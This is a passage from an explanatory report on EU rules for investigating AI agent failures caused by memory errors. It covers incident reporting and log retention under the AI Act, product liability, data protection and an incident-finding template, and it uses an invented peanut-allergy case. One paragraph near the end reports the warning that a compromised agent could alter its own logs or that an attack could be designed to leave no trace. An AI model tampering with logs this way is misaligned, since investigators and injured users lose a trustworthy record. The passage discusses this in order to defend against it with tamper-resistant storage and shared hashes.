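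| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products in general, including most commercial software | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two dates for high-risk systems when it postponed much of the Act. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

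Sources give different dates for when companies must start reporting serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026, while Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the two later dates. Latvijas Banka's reading makes more practical sense. The regulation didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those apply, it is hard to see which systems the reporting duty could cover.

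The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't list specific fields for memory writes, and that six months may be too short for a problem that builds up slowly. Under the six-month minimum, a user's 10 March message about an allergy could be deleted from the log on 10 September, eight days before a harmful action on the 18th. The April merge would still be in the log, but the investigator could no longer check the first record against what the user said.

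The duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. This is usually the firm that assembled the agent, but the memory vendor may hold the record versions. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for many free and open-source components. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. The written agreement is a good place for the provider to secure access to version histories and search ranks.

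A company that makes both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can also order companies it supervises to retain data.

A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a recruitment agent repeatedly dropped the qualifications of applicants from one ethnic group when merging memories, that might count as a serious incident, but losing one applicant's certificate probably wouldn't.

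The malfunction must also have caused the harm. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction is a cause if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably wouldn't have. Indirect harm counts, such as harm from a doctor's wrong decision because of a faulty image analysis. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors.

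A replay with a corrected record tests almost the same thing. The test is hard to apply when a bad merge and a bad search would each have been enough to cause the harm, because correcting only one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause. The provider still has to report the incident, because the duty depends on whether the AI system as a whole caused the harm. But if a vendor and a firm used this test to divide the blame, each could claim to have caused nothing.

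The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report an incident after they or the deployer learn of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may file an incomplete first report, so it can report a lost fact without yet knowing at which stage the agent lost it.

During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists configuration changes, overwritten data and modified logs among the things to consider. Correcting record 17 in the live store could therefore be a problem. In practice, leaving the agent running could also be a problem, because its next merge may overwrite the evidence. The provider should copy the store and its version history first,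 then run any tests on the copy.

### Claims for compensation

An injured user can claim compensation whether or not the AI Act covers the agent. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The user has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show carelessness. Companies can't use the directive to claim for their own losses.

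In the satay case, the firm would be the agent's manufacturer. The memory vendor could be liable too, because a digital service that the product needs to work can count as a component. The vendor would have a defence if the defect came from the firm's design or instructions, so it would matter whether the firm had ignored the protected field. If both companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either one. If the software was still under the firm's control, the firm can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent worked at launch and the merge damaged it later.

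The user normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult without access to the logs. The directive helps in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the user presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
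- **Burden of proof.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has. A vendor that never kept old versions of records cannot hand them over, though the court may still ease the user's burden of proof because the case is complex.

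### Preserving evidence and deleting personal data

Good evidence about memory is mostly personal data, and a record like number 17 contains health information. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision that keeps EU data protection law in force for personal data that companies process under the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions for data the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. These exceptions don't justify keeping every user's full history in case something goes wrong.

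After an incident, the firm can preserve a much smaller set: the relevant messages, every version of the affected records, the prompts and the search results. If the user asks the firm to delete the records, it can remove them from the memory the agent uses and, until the claim ends, keep a copy that only investigators can open. The firm should explain this to the user, who may need the same evidence to win compensation.

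The deletion may later need explaining. Suppose a user asks the agent to forget all health information and months later receives a meal with peanuts. A log entry with the date and source of the request would show that the store deleted the record on instruction, without repeating its contents.

A report also doesn't have to include everything investigators can see. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories instead of free text, because an unusual combination of details can identify someone. A public report on the satay case could state that a merge lost health information, without naming the allergy, the hospital or the date.

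### Whoever holds the logs can shape the finding

In the satay case, the firm has the prompts and the vendor has the record versions. The firm's logs show that the vendor's memory returned no allergy, while the vendor's logs show that the agent ordered food without checking. Both accounts are accurate, but each company's account leaves out a fault on its own side.

Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all. A company can also influence the result without hiding anything, by choosing where the trace begins or which model makes the diagnosis. Automatic diagnosis is still wrong often enough to give companies ample opportunity to do this.

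The logs may also be false. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter them, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that leaves no trace in a report. They recommend tamper-resistant storage. The firm and the vendor can also exchange hashes of their logs soon after an incident. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and if someone later edits the file, the hash will almost certainly no longer match. A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was complete, so an outside investigator should be able to choose which logs to examine.

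Companies may be more open if an honest report doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation, where EU rules require reporting and protect the people who report.

### A template for a stage finding

The template below has two confidence ratings, because an investigator can be certain that a merge lost a fact without knowing whether the loss caused the harm. The example uses the invented satay case.

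| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | On 18 September, the agent ordered a peanut dish for a user who had reported a peanut allergy |
| Checks before tracing | The original message states the allergy. The unchanged system ordered peanuts in 18 of 20 reruns. With that message in the prompt, it did so in 1 of 20. |
| Stage and operation | Compress: the merge in session 9 that turned version 1 of record 17 into version 2 |
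| Evidence and who supplied it | Both versions and the merge call (vendor); the original message and the final prompt (firm) |
| Confidence in the location | High: version 1 contains the allergy and version 2 doesn't |
| Replay result | Restoring the allergy to record 17 cut peanut orders from 18 to 1 of 20 |
| Confidence in the cause | High for the effect of the missing fact; medium for the merge, because nobody replayed the later sessions |
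| Other contributing faults | The firm had no allergen check; adding one prevented all the peanut orders |
| Who controlled what | Vendor: the merge prompt and its model. Firm: order approval |
| Missing evidence | The vendor has retired the model that performed the merge, so nobody could rerun it |
| Changes since the failure | None to the preserved copy; the firm has switched off automatic ordering |

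"High" here means the investigator has read the evidence directly or run a replay with a control. "Medium" means the evidence favours one explanation but a specific test is missing, and "low" means at least one other explanation fits equally well. The template records who controlled each part but has no row for legal liability, so questions of duty and fault are left to people who have also read the contracts and know the law.
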